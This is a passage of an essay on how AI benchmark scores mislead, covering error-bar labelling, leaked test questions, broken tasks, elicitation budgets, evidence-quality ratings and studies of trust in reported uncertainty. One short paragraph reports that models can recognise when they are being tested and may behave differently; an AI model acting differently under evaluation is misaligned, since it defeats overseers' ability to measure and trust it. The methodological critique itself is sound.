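Even specialists often leave error bars unlabelled. Of the 46 visualization conference papers that Correll and Gleicher found displaying averages, 22 had unlabelled error bars. For AI developers, the best available evidence is an informal survey in Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026). He found that most error bars he saw in developers' recent results showed standard errors, often without a clear label. Scale AI labelled the margins on its leaderboard only as a "range". Epoch AI, a research group, labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. METR's report was the only one he found that used 95% intervals as error bars, and the bars were so faint that readers could easily miss them.

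Anthropic described some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that readers cannot tell from this whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. The words "within problems" may also mean that the bars cover only the randomness in a model's answers and not the choice of questions. For an average of ten runs of model A, the margin would be 0.6 points if it covered only that randomness and 3.2 points if it also covered the choice of questions. A useful label therefore needs to give the type of bar and the source of the variation, for example "95% confidence interval, allowing for the choice of questions".

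The axis can distort a comparison even when the error bars are right. If a bar chart starts at 78% instead of zero, A's bar is twice as tall as B's, although its score is only 4% higher. Dots avoid this problem with height, but Hofman and colleagues used dots and people still overestimated the difference. Starting the axis at zero can hide important differences. On a full axis, 99% and 98% look almost identical, although the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

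Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, are even harder to read. They suit quantities that vary enormously, such as the task lengths on METR's time-horizon chart. On such an axis, an interval from 0.1% to 0.4% harmful answers looks as long as one from 1% to 4%, although the second covers ten times as many percentage points. Zero cannot be shown on the axis, so a model with no harmful answers in 300 attempts would either be missing from the chart or need a special mark at its upper bound of 1%. The boulder experiment and Correll and Gleicher's experiments used ordinary axes, so they don't show how non-specialists read error bars on logarithmic ones.

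### Arawjo's graded bars

Arawjo recommends that developers use labelled 95% intervals by default. He accepts that readers who check whether intervals overlap will miss some real differences, but argues that a little extra caution is justified because benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability. He also proposes replacing the error bar with a "smudge plot", which he is considering as the default in his evalstats software. The plot is solid colour inside the 95% interval and fades outside it, to 20% of full strength at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. For model A, the colour would almost vanish at 78% and 90%.

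Arawjo's smudge plot adapts Correll and Gleicher's gradient plot. Correll and Gleicher calculated the fading from a bell-shaped curve, which may not fit a short test, while Arawjo's version works with any method of calculating intervals. The experimental support for the design comes from Correll and Gleicher's experiments with invented polls, snowfall forecasts and investments. Gradient plots removed readers' bias towards values inside the bar but reduced overconfidence only slightly. Neither those experiments nor Arawjo's post included a test of the smudge plot on readers of evaluation scores.

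The solid centre could also reinforce the habit of treating all values inside an interval as equally likely. In a smudge plot of A's score, 81% is as dark as 84%, although 81% is much less likely to be the true accuracy. A violin plot would show this, and Correll and Gleicher found few significant differences in how people performed with violin and gradient plots. Arawjo prefers the smudge plot partly because it takes up less space, which matters on a leaderboard with dozens of models.

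## What a confidence interval leaves out, and how to say so

Whatever method an evaluator uses to calculate the interval around model A's 84%, its width reflects only chance variation in which questions came up and how A answered them. If a tenth of the questions had leaked into A's training data, adding 4,000 more from the same leaky source would cut the margin of error from 3.6 points to about 1, but the score would still be too high. Statisticians call this kind of error a bias because it shifts the score in the same direction every time the test is repeated.

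### Tests that differ from the job

A buyer who reads that a model solves 70% of software problems may expect to use 70% of its work. Whether that is reasonable depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. METR checked this for SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed a software bug. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

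Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. After adjusting for this strictness, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. By comparison, the margin of error for a score of 70% on the benchmark's 500 tasks is 4 points.

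The gap may be smaller in practice. The models had one attempt each and, unlike human programmers, no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025.

Weak construct validity can raise or lower a score, but benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work, so it probably makes models look more useful than they are. Evaluators seldom measure the effect. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

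### Leaked questions

Leaked questions push scores up. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake in the original.

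When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have answered some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It also misses any question that a model has memorised but did not reproduce.

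Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, estimated how much leaked test questions raise scores by comparing accuracy on the original questions and on paraphrases. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a test gained about 19 points on the original wording. But when they ranked 47 older public models by their scores on the paraphrases, no model moved more than three places. They conclude that leaks had raised all the scores by similar amounts.

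The ERNIE result suggests that buyers can't count on rankings of newer models to stay reliable when test questions have leaked. A ranking stays reliable only if the leaks help every model about equally, and ERNIE had been trained on far more of the tests than its rivals.

### Faulty grading and broken tasks

An automatic test can lower a score by rejecting correct work or raise it by passing incomplete work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of those 138. One test, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes that used a different name.

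That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be passed honestly, a perfect model would score 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had added the feature that the hidden test required. Broken tasks lowered the score and leaked information raised it, but the total doesn't show which effect was larger.

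OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that OpenAI considers sound, so they must be passing some of the broken ones.

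Other audits have found faults of similar size:

- *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures on five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of them to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. At that rate, an agent with a score of 60% should have had about 66%. Undeserved passes, which this figure does not cover, would pull the other way.
- *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) looked at 125 tasks that every agent had failed. For 47 of them, the failures were not good evidence that the task was beyond the agents. In 14 cases, the benchmark's own reference solution was broken.
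- *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for agents and found faults that misstated performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

Grading errors are large enough to undermine close comparisons. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ in score by less than the errors in its tests.

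### The wording of the question

Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in how a question is phrased, and that about a fifth of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult. A difficult format lowers scores because a correct answer in the wrong format loses marks. An evaluator who tries several prompts and publishes the best result reports better performance than most users will get.

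Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing the questions in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage, lowered accuracy by about 21 points even for models that had not been trained on the test. They attribute the drop to the paraphrases being harder than the original questions, although the two were meant to be equivalent. This is an extreme case, since HellaSwag's wrong endings were written to be tempting, and rewording can easily change how plausible they seem compared with the right one.

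Changing the task itself can have a similar effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, lost 13.3 and 15.8 points when researchers slightly altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. The models may have overfit to the original versions, or the altered tasks may be harder.

### Why a capability score is a lower bound

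Elicitation is the search for a model's best performance. One setting that matters for it is the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual and many chances to submit an answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget alone.

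| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Better supporting software can also raise scores. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote rules and procedures for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to follow on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. With this help, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.275 higher on average and beat its unaided score in all 72 runs.

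These errors make the score understate a model's capability, which is its best performance under any realistic setup. A model that fails a task may be unable to solve it, or the evaluator may not have found the setup that works. Apart from chance, the score from one realistic setup is therefore a lower bound on capability.

This reasoning assumes that the successes are genuine. The score can exceed the model's real ability if the model has memorised the answers or the grader accepts poor work. The bound applies to what someone could achieve with the model given enough skill and money, so a buyer whose staff write worse prompts than the evaluator did may get results below the published score.

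Some of the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured would be hard to use, too. They counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. Scoring only the first or last submission gave lower results on most benchmarks. The extra attempts help most when the user can recognise success. A hacker usually can, by seeing whether the break-in works, but a novice with five recipes for a toxin may not know which one works.

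A symmetrical interval shows none of this. If a test of hacking ability gives 30%, plus or minus 5 points, an official may take 35% as the worst case. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed 71 hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached that limit, so nobody knows where the scores would have levelled off. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget may understate progress more with each generation.

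The same applies to tests of a model's safeguards. If 300 attempts produce no harmful answer, the upper bound of 1% holds only for attempts like those 300. A more inventive attacker may succeed more often, so the measured rate is a lower bound on what attackers in general can achieve.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which can bias a result in either direction. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 current models can recognise tests at rates well above chance.

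Even an accurate result can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version then became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. The tools and websites that tests rely on also change. Some tasks in AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, became impossible because search engines had closed or begun to block automated visitors.

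### What election results reveal about polls

Weather forecasters find out quickly if their forecasts are biased. They can collect all the days on which they gave a 30% chance of rain and count how many were wet. If it rained on 45% of them, the forecasts were too low, and the forecasters can correct the bias without knowing its cause.

Pollsters can eventually check their estimates against election results. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 American polls with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. All the polls were from the last three weeks of the campaigns, when few voters were still changing their minds. Most pollsters calculate their margins of error with the same formula that evaluators use for a test score, which accounts only for chance variation in who answers.

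| Type of election | Typical error expected from chance | Actual typical error | Results inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% |
| President | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% |

Across all the elections, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the published margins implied. The polls in a race shared part of that error, about 2 points on average, probably because polling companies have trouble reaching the same groups of people and make similar guesses about who will vote. Averaging more polls does not remove this shared error. Averaging a model's scores over ten benchmarks has the same weakness if all ten come from public websites that its developer used for training.

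Doubling the margin on evaluation scores would not reliably cover the missing error. Andrew Gelman, one of the polling researchers, agreed with a reader of *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on his blog, that doubling should not become a general rule. Bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so large, careless surveys can have narrow margins and large errors. For a score of 84%, doubling would give a margin of 7.2 points on a test with 400 questions and 2.0 points on one with 5,000, even if leaked questions had inflated both scores by 10 points. Evaluators should take from the polling study only that the missing error can be as large as the one they report. Audits of AI benchmarks suggest that in AI evaluations it is often much larger.

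The study was possible because there were many polls and a true result for each race. METR's maintainers served a similar purpose for programming by giving a verdict closer to what users care about than the benchmark was. Dangerous capabilities are harder to check. An attack could show that a test for biological weapons was wrong, but people want to find that out before an attack happens. Years without an attack would be little evidence that the test was right, because few people try and other safeguards may have stopped them.

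Other evidence could partly take the place of an election result. In a controlled trial, researchers could give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how well they carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs skills similar to those for the dangerous one. This would test whether a model that scores well on written questions also helps people in practice. But the trial would be slow and expensive, and the harmless procedure might differ from the dangerous one in ways that matter. For hacking, companies' records of real break-ins could provide evidence sooner, although victims don't always know whether the attacker used AI, or which model.

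Keeping a record of negative findings is the least expensive option. Each time an evaluator reports that a model cannot do something, others could try again later with larger budgets and better tools, and publish how often they succeed. If a fifth of such findings were overturned within a year, officials would know roughly how far to trust the next one. The retests would have to use the same version of the model, since success with a newer version might reflect improvements to the model rather than poor testing the first time. The record would also reveal only underestimates of what a model can do, because a later failure does not show that an earlier success was a mistake.

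### How medicine and climate science rate evidence

An evaluator who has no outcomes to check against can still tell readers how good the evidence is. Uncertainty about the quality of evidence is called indirect uncertainty, and the best-known system for expressing it is GRADE, which is used in medicine. GRADE rates the evidence for each effect of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low quality. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and reviewers lower the rating for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, wide intervals, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. The rating appears beside the estimate and its interval, often as a row of one to four plus signs.

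The IPCC has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. To rate confidence, its authors consider how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made it hard to tell from a likelihood. In its 2010 guidance, the IPCC removed the numbers and told authors that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability.

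A single label that combines the strength and quality of evidence can mislead people. Van der Bles and colleagues explain that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) uses such labels, including "carcinogenic to humans" and "probably carcinogenic to humans". These categories describe how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Processed meat and cigarettes are both in the top category, which the public has often taken to mean that they are equally harmful, although smoking is far more dangerous. The agency has also never given "probably" a numerical meaning.

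Readers could make the same mistake if an AI developer labelled its findings "confirmed dangerous capability" and "possible dangerous capability". A minor ability with strong evidence would sound worse than a catastrophic one that nobody had tested properly.

The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that summarises research for schools, gives each teaching method separate ratings for cost, strength of evidence and effect. It shows the strength of evidence as a row of padlocks and the effect as months of extra progress. A teacher can therefore see when a method has a large estimated benefit but weak evidence.

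Some statisticians have tried to turn indirect uncertainty into direct uncertainty. In work that van der Bles and colleagues describe, experts estimated how far the flaws in each medical study might have biased its result, and the researchers added those estimates to the interval. Suppose a panel judged that leaked questions had probably raised A's score by 4 points, give or take 4. The corrected score would be 80%, and the combined margin would be √(3.6² + 4²), or 5.4 points. The new interval, from 74.6% to 85.4%, is lower and wider than the original. It is easier to use than a list of caveats, but only for readers who accept that part of it is the panel's opinion.

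### What a quality label does to readers

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested quality-of-evidence labels in two experiments with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduced the spread of COVID-19. Some also read that the evidence was of high or low quality, and others read nothing about its quality.

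People who saw the label "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective, although the numbers in the graphic were the same. In one of the two experiments, they were also less willing to wear it. People who saw the label "high" answered much like those who saw no label. The differences were small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation for trust and perceived effectiveness.

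The result for people who saw no label matters most for AI, because most scores come without one. If readers assume that unlabelled evidence is good, a developer has little reason to rate its own tests honestly, since a "low" label would hurt it and a "high" one wouldn't help. However, the experiment concerned a familiar kind of health advice during a pandemic, and software buyers may be more suspicious of a seller's figures from the start.

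The lower ratings of effectiveness show that readers partly treated the low-quality label as a sign that the effect was smaller than the number indicated. That was reasonable for eye protection, since weak studies often exaggerate benefits, but it could be a serious mistake for a dangerous-capability test. Suppose a model is reported to have completed 10% of the steps in an attack, and the evidence is rated low quality because the testers had little time. Readers who react as the participants did would conclude that the model is less dangerous than 10% suggests. It may be more dangerous, because the testers may not have had time to bring out its full ability.

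Readers may also disagree about what the labels mean. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that interpretations of "high quality" vary as much as interpretations of "likely". They point out that the standard for high quality differs between fields, which outsiders may not know. A test of software skills that counts as high quality among AI benchmarks might rate poorly by medical standards.

### A rating for evaluations

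GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating translate fairly well:

| Reason in GRADE | Equivalent in an evaluation | What a rater could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the studies | Leaked questions, faulty grading, broken tasks | An audit of passes and failures, and a second score on clean questions |
| Indirect evidence | Tasks unlike the work or threat in question | A comparison with experts' verdicts on complete pieces of work |
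| Inconsistent results | Scores that change with the prompt, tools or budget | Results from several setups |
| Wide intervals | Too few questions or runs | Nothing further, if the interval is already beside the score |
| Unpublished studies | Tests that the developer ran but did not report | A list of all tests, or a repeat by an outsider |

Existing proposals could supply much of this information. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with audit results, checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests and a separate score for a cleaner subset. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, lists several checklists for evaluation quality but complains that some reports don't even identify the model version or the tools the model used. A rater would have to give such a report a low rating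 because it contains too little information to assess.

The rating should apply to a claim rather than a benchmark, just as GRADE rates the evidence for each effect of a treatment separately. A large gap in SWE-bench Verified scores is reasonable evidence that one model is better than another at writing code that passes tests. The scores are poor evidence that a company can use the code without checking it.

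Raters of evidence quality would not always agree. When two of the experts working with Bean and colleagues judged the same benchmark paper, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and a process that relied more on AI flagged 27.4%. A rating with three or four broad levels could probably still be useful despite that much disagreement, but a score out of 100 could not. Ratings would also need a date, because OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation after looking more closely.

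Developers know the most about their own tests, but they are poorly placed to rate them, because even a careful developer may look harder for some errors than for others. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks in its first audit because a model had trouble with them, and an audit of failures mostly finds mistakes that make models look worse than they are. An outside rater could check a random sample of both passes and failures. Government institutes could do this for dangerous capabilities, where secrecy rules out a public audit. For commercial benchmarks, academic groups or the organisations that run leaderboards would most likely do it, though someone would have to pay for the work each time a new benchmark appeared.

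GRADE ratings don't show the direction of the likely error, which evaluation reports need to include. "Low quality" covers both a programming score that leaked answers have inflated and a hacking score that a small budget has lowered, but readers should adjust the first down and the second up. A short phrase can add the direction, such as "probably too high, because many of the questions were public" or "probably too low, because we allowed only one attempt". Nobody seems to have tested whether such phrases stop readers from marking down every score based on weak evidence, but an experiment like the one on eye protection could be used to check.

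## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Readers trusted advice about eye protection less when a label rated the evidence as low quality. Developers may fear that a margin of error beside a benchmark score would have the same effect. People might see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, or as a sign of honesty that makes them trust the speaker more.

Admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest to some people and less competent to others. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe early research by Johnson and Slovic on how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. Most participants in the first study thought the range made the government seem honest. In a similar follow-up, participants were evenly split on its honesty, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. *Algorithm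 Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), a computer security paper, treats these judgements separately, dividing a source's credibility into trustworthiness (seeming objective and honest) and expertise. A range could raise one and lower the other, leaving the average opinion of the source unchanged.

### Five experiments with official figures

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website. The researchers asked separately about trust in a number and trust in the people who produced it.

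In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a vague statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

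| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the vague sentence made a statistically significant difference. The topic hardly mattered, although the British disagree more about climate change than about tigers.

The second experiment, with 877 people, varied the size of the uncertainty around the unemployment figure. Some people saw a numeric range half or twice as wide as the original, while others read that the figure could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size made no clear difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. Trust was a little higher with the smallest uncertainty than with the middle one, but the largest did not differ significantly from either. An evaluator with a margin of 7 points may therefore lose little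 more trust than one with a margin of 2. This is reassuring for anyone who publishes a small test, but it also suggests that readers may not notice how small the test was.

The third experiment compared seven ways of showing uncertainty in a short news article about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" left the 1,200 readers' trust in the number almost unchanged. Adding "±99,000", which gives the same information, lowered it by about half a point, and so did giving the range without the 116,000. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but readers who saw it did not think the figure was any less certain. Compared with the plain figure, none of the seven formats significantly changed trust in the civil servants responsible.

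For the fourth experiment, the researchers published their predictions in advance and recruited 1,050 people representative of the British population by age, gender and region. The subject was migration from the European Union, which is more divisive than unemployment. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28, while neither the range nor the "±" version lowered it significantly. Trust in the civil servants again stayed about the same. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. The "±" version did worse in only one of the two experiments that tested it, so evaluators have only a slight reason to write "84% (80.4% to 87.6%)" instead of "84% ± 3.6 points".

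Across the four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. This means that roughly 56% of people who saw only the estimate trusted it more than the average person who saw a range did, and about 71% trusted it more than the average person who saw the vague sentence did. Trust in the source fell much less, by 0.03 standard deviations for a range and 0.21 for the vague sentence.

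The fifth experiment used a real BBC article from October 2019, which reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers instead saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They saw the figure as slightly more uncertain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. The range included the earlier figure of 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all. The 1,531 participants had chosen to take the survey, and nearly three quarters were men, so they may not represent the BBC's audience.

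An honest evaluator should partly welcome a small loss of trust in the number, because a score from 400 questions is less exact than "84%" looks. A loss of trust in the evaluator would be more worrying, but ranges caused almost none. No format in any of the five experiments significantly increased trust either, so the experiments do not support the hope that being open about uncertainty would increase it.

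### Later studies

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people behind the figure, while the vague statement lowered it by 0.12. These effects varied little between countries, except that the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

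Buyers may treat a score as a forecast, so it matters whether people react differently to uncertainty about the future. Kerr and colleagues tested this with 2,309 people in Britain, who read either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. In both cases, a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number, a range did not, and neither affected trust in the source. The forecast's range was much wider, which complicates the comparison, but a wider range should have lowered trust in the forecast.

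Some studies have found that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues describe one in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025), a margin of error combined with a plain-language summary made health information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians, but the effect on Americans was smaller and not statistically significant.

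In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies had found no effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major flaws in their methods.

Readers can react in opposite ways even when the average effect on trust is zero. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust more among readers whose beliefs matched the evidence than among those whose beliefs conflicted with it. This is compatible with the migration experiment, because someone can dislike immigration and still find the published figure plausible. The finding suggests that a range around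 a high score may disappoint a developer's admirers but make the score easier for sceptics to accept.

### When a score has to be corrected

Admitting uncertainty may help only later, when a reported number turns out to be wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think officials overstated their confidence during the pandemic and lost public trust when the evidence changed.

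Kerr and colleagues report that Batteux and colleagues tested claims about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, giving either a single figure or a range. The range made no difference to trust at first. When participants then saw evidence that contradicted the claim, those who had read the single figure trusted the speaker less than those who had read the range. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a statement from an invented health authority that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, then told them that the finding had changed. Admitting uncertainty again gave some protection against a loss of trust.

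Kerr and colleagues ask whether giving a range still protects the speaker if the true value falls outside it. That will often happen with evaluations, because their intervals account only for chance. Correcting for leaked questions cut ERNIE's average by almost 17 points, far more than an ordinary margin of error. A developer that had printed "±1 point" might then look worse than one that had printed no margin, since readers would feel misled by the narrow range. A sentence about what the margin leaves out would probably protect the developer better, though these experiments did not test one.

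### Margins of error and disagreeing experts

Readers may react worse to experts who contradict each other than to a range from a single expert. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants by the kind of uncertainty they tested, including technical uncertainty (ranges, probabilities and error bars) and consensus uncertainty (disagreement among experts or studies). Most of the harm to credibility and belief appeared in the experiments on disagreement, and disagreement never had a positive overall effect. Gustafson and Rice concluded that technical uncertainty had only positive effects or none.

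The contrast is probably too simple. By their own summary, a study by Johnson and Slovic found that ranges lowered people's opinion of the source's expertise but raised their trust. They also classified the vague sentence from the 2020 experiments as admitting a gap in knowledge, although it stood for the same margin of error as the range. If they had counted it as technical uncertainty, that category would have included clear negative effects. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 papers and found that technical uncertainty and disagreement had similar effects. Technical uncertainty made people's attitudes slightly more negative, by 0.15 standard deviations, and disagreement by 0.12, but neither affected credibility.

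Unlike a range, disagreement gives readers a reason to think a claim is false. Evaluators can appear to disagree when they leave out their margins of error. Suppose two evaluators test the same model on different sets of 400 questions and publish scores of 84% and 81%. If they publish only the scores, one of them seems to have made a mistake. Margins of error would let readers see that chance alone could explain the gap.

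Other disagreements are real. If the evaluators gave the model different tools, they could jointly report "81% to 84%, depending on the tools", which is more useful than two conflicting numbers because it explains the gap. But if they disagree about whether the model is dangerous, a joint range would hide the dispute from the officials who most need to know about it.

### Why authors leave uncertainty out

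Jessica Hullman surveyed 90 people who make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers for *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2020). Participants generally saw the value of showing uncertainty but usually left it out. Some did not know how to calculate it or did not have the information. Others worried about confusing their audience or making the data look questionable. The trust experiments address only the worry about making data look questionable, so they are no help to a developer that omits error bars partly out of habit, as OpenAI does.

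The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates that the evidence cannot support. In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2020), he examines the incentives that tempt researchers to offer them, including the belief that policymakers want a single number and cannot cope with a range. He concludes that the practice has some appeal in at most a few situations and should not be the norm.

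Manski's argument is about the quality of decisions, so it would hold even if reporting ranges reduced trust somewhat. A government agency that treats model A's 84% and a cheaper model's 81% as exact may pay extra for model A. If it knew that the test could not distinguish the two models, it could buy the cheaper one or try both on its own work. Manski also criticizes "dueling certitudes", in which opposing experts give exact but contradictory answers. Two rival launch announcements can easily contradict each other in this way.

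### A speaker with something to sell

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, sums up the 2020 experiments in its *Paper Summary*: "Numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." That is a fair summary for a statistical office, but AI developers differ because they profit when people believe their numbers. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), an article about the meta-analysis of 28 studies, lists scientists, government institutions and newsrooms as the speakers, and many of the messages named no speaker. Readers of the BBC article rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at about 5.3 out of 7, and a company describing its own product may well start lower.

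*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes the closest evidence, a study about side effects from an acne medicine. Speakers generally seemed less credible when they gave a range for the risk instead of a single figure. A fairly narrow range reduced the credibility of a drug company but not that of a local doctor. Admitting the same uncertainty may therefore reduce trust in a seller more than in an independent adviser. However, the study had only 120 participants, all students or university staff, and the drug company was imaginary.

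Admitting uncertainty may also increase trust. Gretton and Mastroianni cite an experiment in which it increased trust in scientists by making them seem less biased. The effect could matter more for developers, who face more suspicion of bias because they are selling the model. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, people who were neutral or negative about a claim trusted balanced messages more than persuasive ones. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people distrusted claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty. This suggests that a developer would gain more trust by saying "no harmful answers in 300 attempts, so the rate could still be as high as 1%" than by saying "the model is safe".

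A developer wants buyers to believe its programming scores, but it may prefer that officials pay little attention to its hacking scores. It could print "84%" for programming with no range, then add the vague sentence from the 2020 experiments to its hacking result. Readers might then discount the hacking result, although vagueness about danger could also alarm them. Readers can check for this difference by comparing how a system card reports uncertainty for abilities and for dangers.

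Other people can also exploit honestly reported uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice mention campaigns that presented the science on tobacco and climate change as unsettled. Such campaigns succeed if the evidence looks too weak to act on, even if they never prove that smoking is safe. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 10 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 22. An opponent of regulation could say the effect was unproven, and a campaigner for regulation could quote only the upper bound of 22.

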